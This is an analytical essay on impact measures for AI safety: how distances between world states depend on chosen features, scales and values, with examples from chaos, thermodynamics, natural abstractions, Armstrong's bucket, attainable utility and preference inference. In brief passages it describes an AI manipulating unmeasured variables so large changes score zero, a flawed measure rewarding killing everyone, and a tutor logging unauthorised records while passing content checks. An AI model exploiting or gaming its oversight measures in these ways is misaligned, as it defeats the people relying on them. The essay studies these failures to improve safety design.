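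Averaging over long periods makes many features more predictable. A city's average rainfall over 30 years, for example, hardly depends on any one disturbance. But an impact measure that used only such averages would miss a flood that killed much of the city's population in an afternoon, unless the designers recorded deaths separately. They would have to decide which brief events were serious enough to record, and they couldn't base that decision on the growth rate of errors.

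Lindner and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary weather and hurricanes. It usually doesn't matter if an AI changes the weather by moving around, but it would matter if the AI caused a hurricane, and both can result from the same chaotic dynamics. Total variation doesn't distinguish the two, because it would be 1 for either change if the AI foresaw it with certainty. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the distance itself has to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

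### Disturbed orbits

Foreseeable changes can also be unimportant. Naiff and Goel repeat an example from Armstrong in which an AI realises it has slightly unbalanced the Earth and can estimate the significant deviations this will cause in the planets' orbits within a billion years. This would displace so much mass that killing all humans would be trivial by comparison.

As it stands, the example conflicts with the Solar System's predictability horizon. A billion years is 200 Lyapunov times, in which an error grows by a factor of about 10⁸⁷. To predict Earth's position that far ahead, even with an error as large as its distance from the Sun, the AI would need to know Earth's present position to about 10⁻⁷⁶ metres. An atomic nucleus is about 10⁻¹⁵ metres across. The AI could be sure that its action would change the planets' positions, but not how, as with the redrawn hurricane. Its forecasts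 with and without the action would be practically the same, so a measure that counted only foreseeable differences would correctly ignore the deviations.

The objection applies again over a shorter span. Suppose the AI launches so much material into space that Earth's year becomes a thousandth of a second longer. After a million years, Earth will be 1,000 seconds behind where it would have been. Earth moves at about 30 kilometres per second, so that delay amounts to 30,000 kilometres, more than twice Earth's diameter. A million years is only a fifth of the Lyapunov time, and chaos increases an error by only 22% in that period, so an AI with good measurements could foresee the delay.

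Earth has over ten trillion times the mass of all the people on it. If the measure multiplies mass by foreseeable displacement, a delay in Earth's orbit that no one would ever notice counts for vastly more than the death of everyone alive. The measure would then give the AI a reason to kill everyone if doing so let it correct the orbit.

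## Macroscopic variables and natural abstractions as a natural scale

A designer can use the growth of errors to decide how far ahead to look, but only after someone has listed the features. A second argument from physics provides a way to choose them. A few coarse variables, such as the pressure and temperature of a gas, obey their own laws, so anyone who wants to predict the gas has a reason to use them, whatever their goals. If the rest of the world has such variables, a designer could record those and ignore everything else.

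### Why a few numbers describe a gas

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a complete classical description needs six numbers for each, three for its position and three for its velocity. But someone who wants to know how hard the air pushes on its container needs only three numbers in total. For a gas at ordinary pressures,

PV = NkT

where P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature above absolute zero (in kelvins) and k a fixed constant. Halving the volume at the same temperature doubles the pressure, and practically every arrangement of the molecules gives the same result.

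Few variables work like this. The speed of the molecule nearest the lid, for example, soon depends on where its neighbours were, and then on where their neighbours were, so a forecaster eventually needs to know about the whole gas. Gell-Mann and Hartle (2008), in *Quasiclassical Coarse Graining and Thermodynamic Entropy*, attribute the difference to conservation. They divide a box into cells and record each cell's average energy, momentum and number of particles. Collisions inside a cell transfer energy between particles but can't create or destroy it, so the cell's total changes only when energy crosses the boundary.

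Everything else about the cell settles quickly. A molecule of air hits another about every ten-billionth of a second, and after a few collisions the cell's averages are enough to predict the spread of speeds among its molecules. Temperature differences across a metre of still air, by contrast, take hours to even out. In the meantime, the flows between neighbouring cells can be calculated from their averages alone, and the flows determine the next averages. With some further approximations, this calculation gives the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for moving fluids. Gell-Mann and Hartle call such averages *quasiclassical variables*. A quantity that is only nearly conserved can also be used if it changes slowly.

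The argument also limits the resolution. Cells have to be wide compared with the range of the forces between particles, and they have to contain many particles, because the number N in a cell fluctuates randomly by a fraction of about 1/√N. That is 1% for 10,000 molecules and 0.001% for ten billion. A single cell that fills the whole box gives a perfectly predictable description, but only because its totals never change. According to Gell-Mann and Hartle, the finest descriptions that still follow classical laws are a feature of the universe and not a matter of choice.

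This would be a natural resolution, but it is far too fine for an impact measure. A cube of air a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about 25 million molecules, and an AI's cooling fan would disturb a great many of these cubes. Coarser descriptions can follow laws too. Gell-Mann and Hartle's range extends from the finest descriptions to those that cover only what a creature finds worth its attention in its surroundings. They say that quantum mechanics by itself favours no description over another. People use the quasiclassical ones because the regularities are useful, for instance in finding food.

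In the corridor, the squares the vases occupy and the gaps between them all stay the same without the AI, so conservation rules out neither of the two descriptions that differed on SWAP and SHIFT.

Even whether a change is irreversible depends on the coarse-graining and on how much effort someone will put into reversing it. Gell-Mann and Hartle give the example of shredding a document into strips, which seemed to destroy it until 1979, when people pieced together classified papers from the US embassy in Tehran and published them. Many offices then switched to machines that cut in two directions. A measure that penalised only irreversible changes would have penalised strip-shredding before 1979 but not afterwards.

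### Jaynes's two kinds of argon

The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that entropy depends on which variables an experimenter chooses to record. The entropy of a gas is k times the logarithm of W, the range of microscopic states compatible with those variables, so a different list of variables can give a different entropy. In *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, Jaynes (1965) gives the example of a crystal of Rochelle salt, which one experimenter describes by its temperature and pressure and another by its temperature, strain and electric polarisation. Each finds an entropy that depends on the chosen variables, so "the" entropy of the crystal has no meaning until someone specifies them.

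Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, shows that the choice of macroscopic variables has physical consequences. Suppose argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which are identical except that A2 dissolves in an undiscovered element called Whifnium. A partition in a vessel separates half a mole of each, at the same temperature and pressure. Someone removes it and the gases mix.

For a chemist today, nothing has happened, because the temperature, pressure and energy are all the same as before. A later chemist who has Whifnium would say that the entropy has risen by

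ΔS = nR ln 2 ≈ 5.8 joules per kelvin

where n is the number of moles, here one, and R is the gas constant. The later chemist can also put this knowledge to use. A piston made of Whifnium lets A2 through but not A1, and a second invented element does the reverse. With both pistons, the chemist could have mixed the gases slowly and obtained TΔS of work, about 1,700 joules at room temperature, which is enough to lift an adult two and a half metres. Yet the two chemists may be describing the same process down to the path of every atom, and neither has made a mistake.

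Warming the same mole of argon by one degree in a sealed vessel adds about 0.04 joules per kelvin of entropy. If a measure scored actions by how much entropy they add, today's chemist would score warming above mixing, but the later chemist would score mixing over a hundred times higher than warming.

Jaynes requires the chosen variables to have reproducible connections with one another, such as an equation of state. This requirement rules out the speed of the molecule nearest the lid. But both chemists' lists meet it, and Jaynes adds that a physical system always has further macroscopic variables that nobody is controlling yet. Tseng and Caticha (2001), in *Yet another resolution of the Gibbs paradox*, likewise hold that a system has many entropies and that someone has to choose between them.

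Gell-Mann and Hartle's argument is compatible with this. The amount of A1 in each part of the vessel is conserved and spreads slowly, so it would be a good quasiclassical variable if anyone could measure it. The list of useful variables therefore grows with technology, which is a problem for a designer whose AI may be the one to discover Whifnium. Jaynes points out that someone who manipulates an unlisted variable can always make others think they are seeing a violation of the second law of thermodynamics. An AI that manipulated such a variable could make large changes that would score zero on a measure built from today's variables.

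### Information that survives at a distance

People and an AI might still settle on many of the same variables if only a little information about any one thing reaches the rest of the world. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes this idea as the *natural abstraction hypothesis* in AXRP's 2022 interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. According to the hypothesis, many kinds of agent will converge on roughly the same concepts, which are mostly the ones people already use and mostly summarise information that remains relevant far away.

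*The Telephone Theorem* treats the whole world as a version of the children's game in which a message is whispered down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂ and so on the later versions, each depending on earlier versions only through the one just before it. The information a version carries about M₀ can never increase along the line or fall below zero, so it must level off. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* gives the condition for a step to lose no information, which is that the new version always supports the same odds about M₀ as the previous one. Any information that survives indefinitely must therefore pass from one version to the next with practically no loss.

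Suppose the message is a yes or a no, and each person has a 1% chance of reversing it. After 100 people, the message is right only 57% of the time and carries about 0.013 bits of information, compared with one bit at the start. After 500 people, it is right almost exactly half the time. Small errors at each step can therefore erase a message, while a quantity that is passed on without error, such as the total energy of an isolated gas, survives any number of steps.

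For a physical object, the successive versions are nested shells of the surrounding space. Anything that affects the world beyond a shell has to pass through that shell. Wentworth gives a water bottle as an example of an object with a small surviving summary. The bottle contains an enormous number of molecules, but because it is solid, six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid.

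Wentworth expects agents to converge because an agent can influence distant things only through information that reaches them. Language learning also provides some evidence. A million-bit picture can take 2 to the power of a million forms, and learning by brute force which of them show an apple could require about that many labelled examples. Babies need only one or two, so they must already have some idea of which groupings deserve a word, as a solution to Watanabe's problem of too many properties would require. But babies all have human brains, so their success is weaker evidence about what an AI would learn.

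The theorem is modest and doesn't give a distance at which the details disappear. *Uncharitable Summary*, a critical response, calls the mathematics close to tautological because it amounts to saying that nobody can keep losing information for ever. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth says that the mathematics does not yet deal with agents, and accepts that different information can travel in different directions. For example, a house might beam a television programme from one antenna and its residents' heart rates from another, so the surviving summary would depend on which way the shells extend.

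Purposes can matter too. Wentworth says that a whale belongs partly with fish and partly with mammals. Fish are the better guide to its body shape, and mammals to its genes and metabolism. If an AI replaced a whale with a shark, the size of the change would depend on whether someone wanted to know about body shape or about genes and metabolism.

### Natural latents

A later result replaces distance with a more exact condition. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains those predictions with a latent variable, which is something a model uses to explain observations without being one of them. For example, an unseen temperature might explain the readings of two thermometers. Alice's latent Λ (a capital lambda) is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

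mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means once Alice knows Λ, learning about X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂. Redundancy means she could work out Λ from either X₁ or X₂ alone. In a gas at equilibrium, temperature approximately meets both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, chaos makes the details of one chunk useless for predicting those of another some distance away.

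The main theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, that they make the same predictions about both, and that each agent's latent satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

To prove the exact case, suppose Alice's latent is natural, and fix the value of Bob's. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's. For the converse, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is a function of whatever he uses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is redundancy.

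The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine a coin of unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 flips. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about whether the first had more heads or tails. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most twice that, about 0.12 bits. But natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ share some quantity that either alone would reveal, and are independent once that quantity is known.

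This result is most useful for impact measures when an AI changes its theory of the world. A measure defined in terms of atoms might stop working once the AI thinks in terms of quarks. But if the new theory makes the same predictions about two chunks of gas and explains everything they have in common, temperature must still be a function of the new theory's variables. Designers would still have to find that function inside the AI. *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's annual research update, describes a programme that aims to understand abstraction well enough to search an AI's internal concepts for a good target.

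The guarantee covers only predictions on which the two agents agree. A human and an AI that knows about Whifnium can agree about pressure and temperature, so the human's concept of temperature translates into the AI's terms. The theorem does not provide the human with a term for the difference between A1 and A2.

Natural latents can also help with Miller's weather words. Let X₁ be the wetness of a street and X₂ the water in a nearby rain gauge. Both show whether it has rained, and they have little else in common, so rain is approximately a natural latent. "Minnesotan" isn't, because a wet street doesn't show whether the weather is hot. Unlike an appeal to simplicity, this test doesn't depend on the starting vocabulary. But if X₁ and X₂ are complete weather reports from two ends of a town with the same weather, the natural latent is the whole state of the weather. Both of Miller's vocabularies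 describe that state equally well, so natural latents no longer prevent the reversal.

### Temperature and its inverse

This happens because the theorem identifies information, not a scale. Any two natural latents for the same X₁ and X₂ determine each other, so if temperature is natural, its logarithm and its inverse are too. Physicists use all three, and Gell-Mann and Hartle's equations contain the inverse temperature. Suppose one action warms the magnet of a hospital scanner from 4 kelvins to 8, and another warms a room from 293 kelvins to 303.

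| Variable | Change in the magnet | Change in the room |
|---|---|---|
| temperature T | 4 | 10 |
| ln T | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 1/T | 0.125 | 0.0001 |

The room changes more in temperature, but the magnet changes more on the other two scales. An impact measure needs one of these scales, or another, to assign a weight to a change in temperature, and it needs a metric to combine that change with other changes.

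Natural latents do somewhat better on resolution, since they exclude details that only one part of the world reveals. How much they exclude depends on the size of the parts. An estimate of a gas's temperature from the speeds of N molecules has a typical relative error of √(2/(3N)). At room temperature, that is about 0.0000002 degrees for a cube of air about 3 millimetres across, which contains about 10¹⁸ molecules, and about 0.0002 degrees for a cube a hundredth as wide, which contains about 10¹². Both errors are far below a tenth of a degree, so a designer who wants to ignore temperature differences smaller than that needs some other reason.

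### Averaging over many goals

In the AXRP interview, the host Daniel Filan asks whether natural abstractions are related to Turner's proposal to measure impact by changes in the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Wentworth answers that they are directly related, because most things in a large world are far away, so most goals mainly concern faraway things. An action affects those goals only through information that travels that far, so averaging over many goals should pick out the natural abstractions.

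A simple version of the argument is easy to check. Let u₁, …, uₘ be the goals, and define

R = the average over all i of |uᵢ(with the action) − uᵢ(without it)|

If every goal depends only on the summary that reaches distant places, an action that leaves the summary unchanged scores zero. So the average ignores details that never reach distant places, as Wentworth expects. Suppose the summary has two variables, x and y, and each goal is a weighted sum, uᵢ = aᵢx + bᵢy. Increasing x by one scores the average of |aᵢ|, and increasing y by one scores the average of |bᵢ|. These averages are the weights on x and y, and they depend entirely on which goals the designer includes.

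Spreading the goals evenly over the world has strange results, even though it looks neutral. Suppose there are 1,000 planets, and each goal concerns the state of one planet, with the same number of goals for each. A goal is worth 1 if its planet stays as it would have been without the AI, and 0 otherwise. Killing everyone on Earth then gets an impact score of 0.001, while rearranging the rocks on two lifeless planets gets 0.002. If the designer includes only the goals that people actually have, the order presumably reverses. Wentworth's argument depends on the premise that most things are far away, and for the same reason an even spread of goals gives Earth almost no weight.

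The SafeLife results give the idea mixed support. Preserving one random goal protected the green patterns, but preserving several worked less well, even though averaging over more goals would be expected to work better.

### The urn

A measure that recorded only the information reaching distant places would miss some changes that people care about. In the corridor, all five actions look the same from the other side of town. SWAP and BREAK don't change the traffic, the weather or prices, so the measure would score both at zero, but the family would object to either. It would also miss a patient's pain that nobody else learns about, or the loss of an only backup before anyone needs it. Wentworth says that people care about large-scale things such as trees and trousers, not the motion of individual air molecules. That seems right, but a family urn is also a large-scale thing, and it differs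 from the other vases in its history, which people outside the house may never learn.

Natural latents can include the urn if the designer chooses different parts of the world to compare. Wentworth and Lorell note that whatever stays the same while everything else is scrambled should be a natural latent between an earlier and a later state. Let X₁ be the corridor today and X₂ the corridor in a year's time, with no AI in the house. The urn will still be on square 1, so an observer who can tell it from the other vases can learn its position from either X₁ or X₂. Its position is therefore part of the latent, which SWAP now changes.

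But a new scratch on the skirting board also lasts for years, so comparing the corridor with itself a year later includes the scratch as well as the urn. Comparing the corridor with the rest of the town leaves out both. A designer who wants to count the urn and ignore the scratch has to know which of them the family cares about.

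## Whether a useful state distance can be neutral about values

The urn and the scratch illustrate a general argument that every useful measure needs information about what people want:

1. Every distance between states depends on a choice of features, weights, resolution and metric.
2. For most pairs of actions, some choice reverses which one has the greater impact.
3. Nothing in physics selects one choice.
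4. The choices that give useful verdicts are the ones that reflect what people care about.

If all four premises are true, no useful distance between states is neutral about values. A distance is neutral if a designer could choose it without any information about what people want. It is useful if an AI with a penalty based on it avoids serious damage but still gets ordinary work done.

The premise about reversals is easy to prove if designers may use any feature. Suppose actions A and B lead to two different states, neither of which is the baseline. If the only feature is whether the world is in A's state, A scores 1 and B scores 0. Using B's state instead reverses the scores. Nobody would build a measure on such features, so the dispute is over which choices are reasonable, and whether anyone can identify them without mentioning what people want.

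### The bucket of water

The usual test case comes from Armstrong's post *Reversible changes* (2019). A robot's fastest route runs through a shallow pool, and taking it would knock a bucket of water into the pool. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. If people care only about roughly how much water the bucket holds, the robot can undo the spill by dipping the bucket in the pool. If they care about the salts, undoing the spill takes a lot of difficult work, and if they care about those exact molecules, undoing it is impossible.

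Armstrong gives a reason for each attitude. The water may be ordinary, or someone may have balanced its salts for an industrial process, or it may be from the last bath someone's husband took before he died.

The spill is physically the same each time. A distance d(s, b) depends only on the state s and the baseline b. If these describe only the pool, the bucket and the robot, the distance must be the same for ordinary water and the bath water. Adding the mourner's memories to the state isn't enough, because a designer would still have to know that these memories make the water precious, while a memory of filling the bucket for the garden would not.

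In some situations the robot must not kick the bucket, but in others it may or should. It can't leave the bucket alone whenever it is in doubt. Armstrong points out that almost any action could do huge and irreparable harm by the standards of some possible goal, so a robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing.

*Learning What to Change* (2026) describes a similar problem in educational software. An AI tutor must log a learning event when a student submits new work. It is not authorised to log one when it is only explaining something, and a second entry for the same attempt is a duplicate. In 180 trials before special training, the tutor's answers passed the content check 169 times, but it left the records correct only 92 times. Comparing the tables could catch a duplicate, but an unauthorised entry may look identical to a required one.

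### Neutral, safe and useful

In an AXRP interview about side effects, Krakovna says an impact measure probably can't be both neutral about values and useful, and credits the point to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. A comment on Turner's post *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists three properties that are hard to combine: being independent of values, preventing every catastrophe, and leaving the AI able to do something.

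A penalty can easily rule out every catastrophic action without using any information about values if the AI doesn't also have to be useful. Suppose the task is worth at most 1 and doing nothing is worth 0. Let the penalty's weight μ be 1, and let the penalty R be 0 for doing nothing and 1.01 for everything else. Acting then earns at most 1 − 1.01 = −0.01, so the AI never acts.

Krakovna doesn't think neutrality matters much. In the AXRP interview, she says that human preferences can enter through the representation the measure uses or through the weights on the options it protects. She distinguishes these weights from μ in her comment on the bucket. If the robot is on its way to put out a fire, a small μ lets it kick the bucket even if the water has some value. The weights determine how much the water matters compared with other things in the robot's way.

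If designers have to teach an AI what people want, they could arguably teach it all of human values and drop the impact measure. Krakovna is unsure how much easier the measure would be to learn than all of human values, but expects that people could inspect a separate term for low impact more easily than a single reward that covers everything.

### Agreement on extreme cases

Reasonable measures that disagree about buckets may still agree about catastrophes. Unless one action dominates the other, agreement depends on how far the weights can differ. Suppose the metric is a weighted sum in which no weight is more than k times any other, and let a and b be the total changes that actions A and B make when every weight is 1. If a is more than k times b, A has the greater impact even when all its changes have the smallest weight and all of B's have the largest.

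With k = 1,000, for example, designers can disagree a thousandfold about how much each household matters and still agree that disrupting a million households is a bigger change than disrupting a hundred. This limits the argument, because Armstrong and Levinstein most wanted to prevent extreme cases. But someone has to choose k, and the two purposes in the Venus example needed ratios that differed by a factor of a million. Most everyday choices, such as whether to kick a bucket or walk around it, also involve much smaller differences than the one between a hundred households and a million.

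### Later consequences instead of values

A physical standard might work better if it covered what happens afterwards as well as the bucket itself. Donald Hobson suggests this in a comment under Armstrong's post. His version uses descriptions that stay useful for prediction, as pressure and temperature do for a gas. The robot would have an hour to act and another hour to reverse the action. The action counts as reversible if the robot could bring all such descriptions close to what they would have been had it done nothing.

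If the water is going into a nuclear reactor that will explode unless the water contains the right salts, the radiation level is one of these descriptions, so the robot leaves the bucket alone. If someone is about to empty the bucket into the pool anyway, the robot can kick it. Hobson's test therefore separates important industrial water from ordinary water without referring to anyone's wishes.

The bath water is a harder case. The robot could refill the bucket from the pool before anyone came back, and perhaps nothing would happen differently, except that the mourner would be keeping the wrong water. Some people would say that a loss nobody discovers is no loss, and others that this is a terrible thing to do to someone. Physics can't settle that disagreement because it is about values.

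Hobson also suggests the AI shouldn't knowingly affect large amounts of energy, which would stop it from steering hurricanes or setting off nuclear weapons. But warming an Olympic swimming pool by 20 degrees takes about 210 gigajoules, while the food one person eats in 40 years contains about 150. A measure based on energy could therefore count warming the pool as a larger impact than killing a swimmer who would have lived another 40 years.

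Michael Cohen, another commenter, would look at the cost of replacing the salt mixture. For most goals that need the mixture, losing it is roughly as bad as having to pay to make it again. A measure that averages over many goals would therefore penalise the loss of an expensive mixture more than the loss of a cheap one, without any information about human preferences. This seems right for the industrial water. But by this standard the bath water is worth about as much as tap water, since hardly any possible goal depends on those particular molecules.

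### A metric that agents with different goals could share

*Distance Functions are Hard*, a forum post, argues that the distance a researcher wants is often value-laden, so defining it is as difficult as specifying human values. The post also describes a small group's attempt to define when two mathematical proofs use the same ideas. The group tried counting proofs as similar if a series of minor edits led from one to the other. But minor edits can also connect unrelated proofs, because someone can add an unrelated one-line proof to the end of a long one and then delete the long proof a little at a time.

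One commenter doubts that such distances have to depend on values. If there were one AI for every possible goal, the commenter argues, almost all of them should be able to agree on a metric that each could use in its thinking with negligible disadvantage, even though they could never agree on a goal. *Distance Functions are Hard* replies that because there are infinitely many possible goals, "almost all" requires a way of weighing them against each other, which is itself a set of values. For example, a rule that gave most of the weight to goals about dust would favour a metric that tracks dust.

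The proposal also concerns a metric for an AI to think with, which has to meet a lower standard than a metric used in a penalty. An AI that thinks in miles can convert to kilometres when it needs to, and the commenter argues that AIs could correct for any bias a metric introduced. But an AI that maximises u − μR has no reason to correct a bias in R, because R is part of its goal.

Another commenter says that people don't need a single best distance, since they sometimes want the distance by air and sometimes the travel time. This is true of maps, but the purpose of an impact measure is to protect what people care about, so choosing a distance that suits this purpose depends on values.

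People with opposite goals can share an impact measure. Suppose one neighbour wants to remove a dam and another wants to keep it. The first neighbour's utility is c₁φ₁ + … + cₙφₙ, and the second's is the same sum with every sign reversed. A measure that weights each feature φᵢ by the absolute value of cᵢ is the same for both, and both would agree that removing the dam is a big change. Someone who doesn't care about the dam would give it a weight of zero and get a different measure.

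An impact measure therefore needs to include the things that matter to people, but not which outcomes they prefer. Armstrong likewise holds that defining low impact requires some human preferences but not all of them, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. Such a measure doesn't favour one neighbour over another, but it still isn't neutral in the sense of the argument, because its designer had to know that the dam matters.

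*Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* uses "neutral" in another sense, for something that benefits all values equally. It measures this by the standard deviation of the benefits, whereas Turner's penalty uses the average size of the changes. If an AI improves three people's prospects by 2 points each, the average size is 2 and the standard deviation is 0. If it instead gives one person a point, takes a point from another and leaves the third alone, the average size is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.82. So the more neutral action can have the greater impact. Measuring neutrality this way also still requires someone to list the values to compare.

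### Impact as a change in what agents can attain

Turner proposes measuring impact by changes in agents' ability to get what they want, rather than by a distance between states. According to *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, something has to be physically different for an event to feel like a big deal, but a physical difference isn't enough. A person who loses their sight or gets locked in a room may consider it a disaster, although every object is still the same kind of thing as before. Conversely, a commenter imagines a pile of money moving from the Moon to Alpha Centauri. Its owner couldn't reach it in either place, so the impact is small despite the enormous distance.

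Lindner and colleagues give a general formula for measures of this kind:

d(s, b) = w₁ f(V₁(b) − V₁(s)) + … + wₘ f(Vₘ(b) − Vₘ(s))

Here m is the number of goals, Vᵢ(s) is how much of goal i the agent could achieve starting from state s, wᵢ is the weight on that goal, and f turns the difference into a penalty. In Turner's version, attainable utility preservation, f is the absolute value and every weight is 1/m. The variant in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) averages only the losses, so the agent incurs no penalty for making a goal easier to achieve.

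An ordinary state distance is a special case of the formula. Suppose goal i is to make feature φᵢ as large as possible, and the agent has no time to act, so that Vᵢ(s) is φᵢ(s). If f is the absolute value, the formula becomes the weighted L1 distance. Every reversal that comes from changing the features or weights of that distance can therefore also come from changing the goals or their weights in the formula.

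Suppose the robot in the bucket example can either kick the bucket (KICK) or walk through a flower bed (DETOUR). KICK causes a loss of 0.01 for the goal of having a bucket of any water, 0.4 for the goal of having the salt mixture and 1 for the goal of keeping the bath water. DETOUR causes a loss of 0.3 for the goal of having flowers. The goals on each list have equal weights.

| Goals on the list | KICK | DETOUR |
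|---|---|---|
| any water, flowers | 0.005 | 0.15 |
| any water, salt mixture, flowers | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| any water, bath water, flowers | 0.34 | 0.10 |

Adding either the salt mixture or the bath water to the list reverses the order. Changing the weights can also reverse it; for example, doubling the weight on flowers in the second row puts DETOUR first again.

In a comment under Armstrong's post, Turner argues that kicking the bucket disturbs most goals slightly, so the robot would walk around it, which does no harm. Armstrong replies that in other cases the robot has to kick the equivalent of the bucket. Krakovna sums up the dispute as a dilemma. The measure isn't neutral if designers use information about human preferences to choose the goals, but without that information it can't reliably distinguish valuable water from worthless water.

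Turner doesn't need the measure to get buckets right, though. The aim is an AI that doesn't take away people's power to get what they want, and losing that power would hurt almost any goal they have. In the discussion of *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, one reader objects that the AI would need a detailed understanding of human values. Another answers that maximising a slightly wrong goal could be catastrophic, while a penalty based on slightly wrong goals might still work. In SafeLife, a penalty based on a single random goal worked, which offers some support for this. The argument gives good reason to expect such a measure to prevent disasters without much information about values, but not to expect it to protect the bath water.

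### Asking people which features matter

If a measure needs to reflect human preferences, an AI could ask people about them. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe a robot that must turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and others require it to open a door or move a box that may contain something fragile. The robot knows it may change some features and must not change others, and it treats changes to the rest as forbidden until the user says otherwise.

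The robot first works out which questions could affect its plan, so that it doesn't ask the user unnecessary ones. It finds the best plan when it is free to change every unknown feature, and notes which features that plan changes. It then forbids itself from changing various combinations of those features and plans again. It doesn't need to ask about a feature that none of these plans would change.

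The robot then chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most it could lose by not having asked something else. Suppose that permission to cross the carpet would save six minutes, permission to open a door would save four, and the robot can ask about only one. If it asks about the carpet, it could lose at most four minutes, which happens if the user says no but would have allowed the door. If it asks about the door, it could lose six, so it should ask about the carpet.

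Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 random layouts with ten carpets each. It always found a question as good as the best one from an exhaustive search. A faster, greedy method did about as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, but did worse by comparison as the number grew. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), the same researchers consider a robot that has no plan it knows to be safe. The robot asks about side effects, as few as possible, until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

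These robots can ask only about features they already have. If the bucket's only feature is the amount of water in it, the robot will ask whether it may change that amount. The mourner might well say yes, thinking of evaporation.

Newer work lets people teach the features too. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot names a feature it doesn't understand and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. In one task, the standard deviation of that feature across demonstrations rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099 with it, which presumably gives the robot more to learn from. But people also became less careful about the other features, and the standard deviation of one more than tripled. A robot that learned from everything in the demonstration might underestimate how much those features matter.

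*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) addresses a related ambiguity. When a person corrects a robot's movement, many features change at once, and the robot can't infer which one the person meant to correct. If the person instead moves an object while the robot's path stays fixed, only that object can explain the correction.

### Inferring what matters from how people leave things

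A robot may also be able to learn without asking, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, infer the weights from a single look at a room. For each set of weights θ, their algorithm considers every history that could have led to the present state s₀ and adds up the probabilities:

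p(s₀ | θ) = the sum of p(history | θ) over all histories that end in s₀

It then searches for the θ that makes the present state most likely. The algorithm assumes people nearly always choose an action that is much better than the others, but choose almost at random when the actions are about equally good.

For example, suppose someone who didn't care about a vase would have a 10% chance of breaking it each day. The vase would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of surviving 30 days, so a robot is about 24 times as likely to find it intact if the person is careful never to break it. If the vase stands where nobody walks, it survives either way, and the robot learns nothing about whether the person cares about it.

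Shah and colleagues compared this method with a penalty on changed features and with relative reachability. They ran the comparison in small simulated rooms where a person called Alice had been acting before the robot arrived.

| Test | Changed features | Relative reachability | Inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| vase on the way to a door | success | success | success |
| fragile toy train that moves | failure | success | success |
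| apples to pick, with no stated task | failure | failure | success |
| train that needs a battery, which the stated task omits | failure | failure | success |
| vase far from Alice's route | success | success | failure |

The penalty on changed features made the robot break the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. In the battery test, both penalties treated putting a new battery in the train as a side effect. The robot that inferred its weights concluded that Alice wanted the train to run, because one battery was gone and the train was still running.

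The same robot broke the vase far from Alice's route because Alice had never had a chance to break it. When the robot wasn't given Alice's starting point, it considered routes that passed the vase and avoided breaking it. The result also depends on how long the robot assumes Alice has been acting. A longer period makes an intact vase stronger evidence that she cares about it, but makes two picked apples suggest that she hardly wants apples.

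Shah and colleagues wrote the features by hand and told the robot exactly how its world works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with neural networks, and its algorithm reproduced a skill from a single state in a physics simulator. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Cohen suggests looking for high-level features that people seem to be optimising and penalising irreversible changes to those. A designer would then not have to list the features, but they would still come from what people want.

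People depend on some things that they did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of atmospheric oxygen. It is there in spite of human activity, so their method would not infer that anyone wants it. They think this hardly matters for a household robot but could become important for more capable AI.
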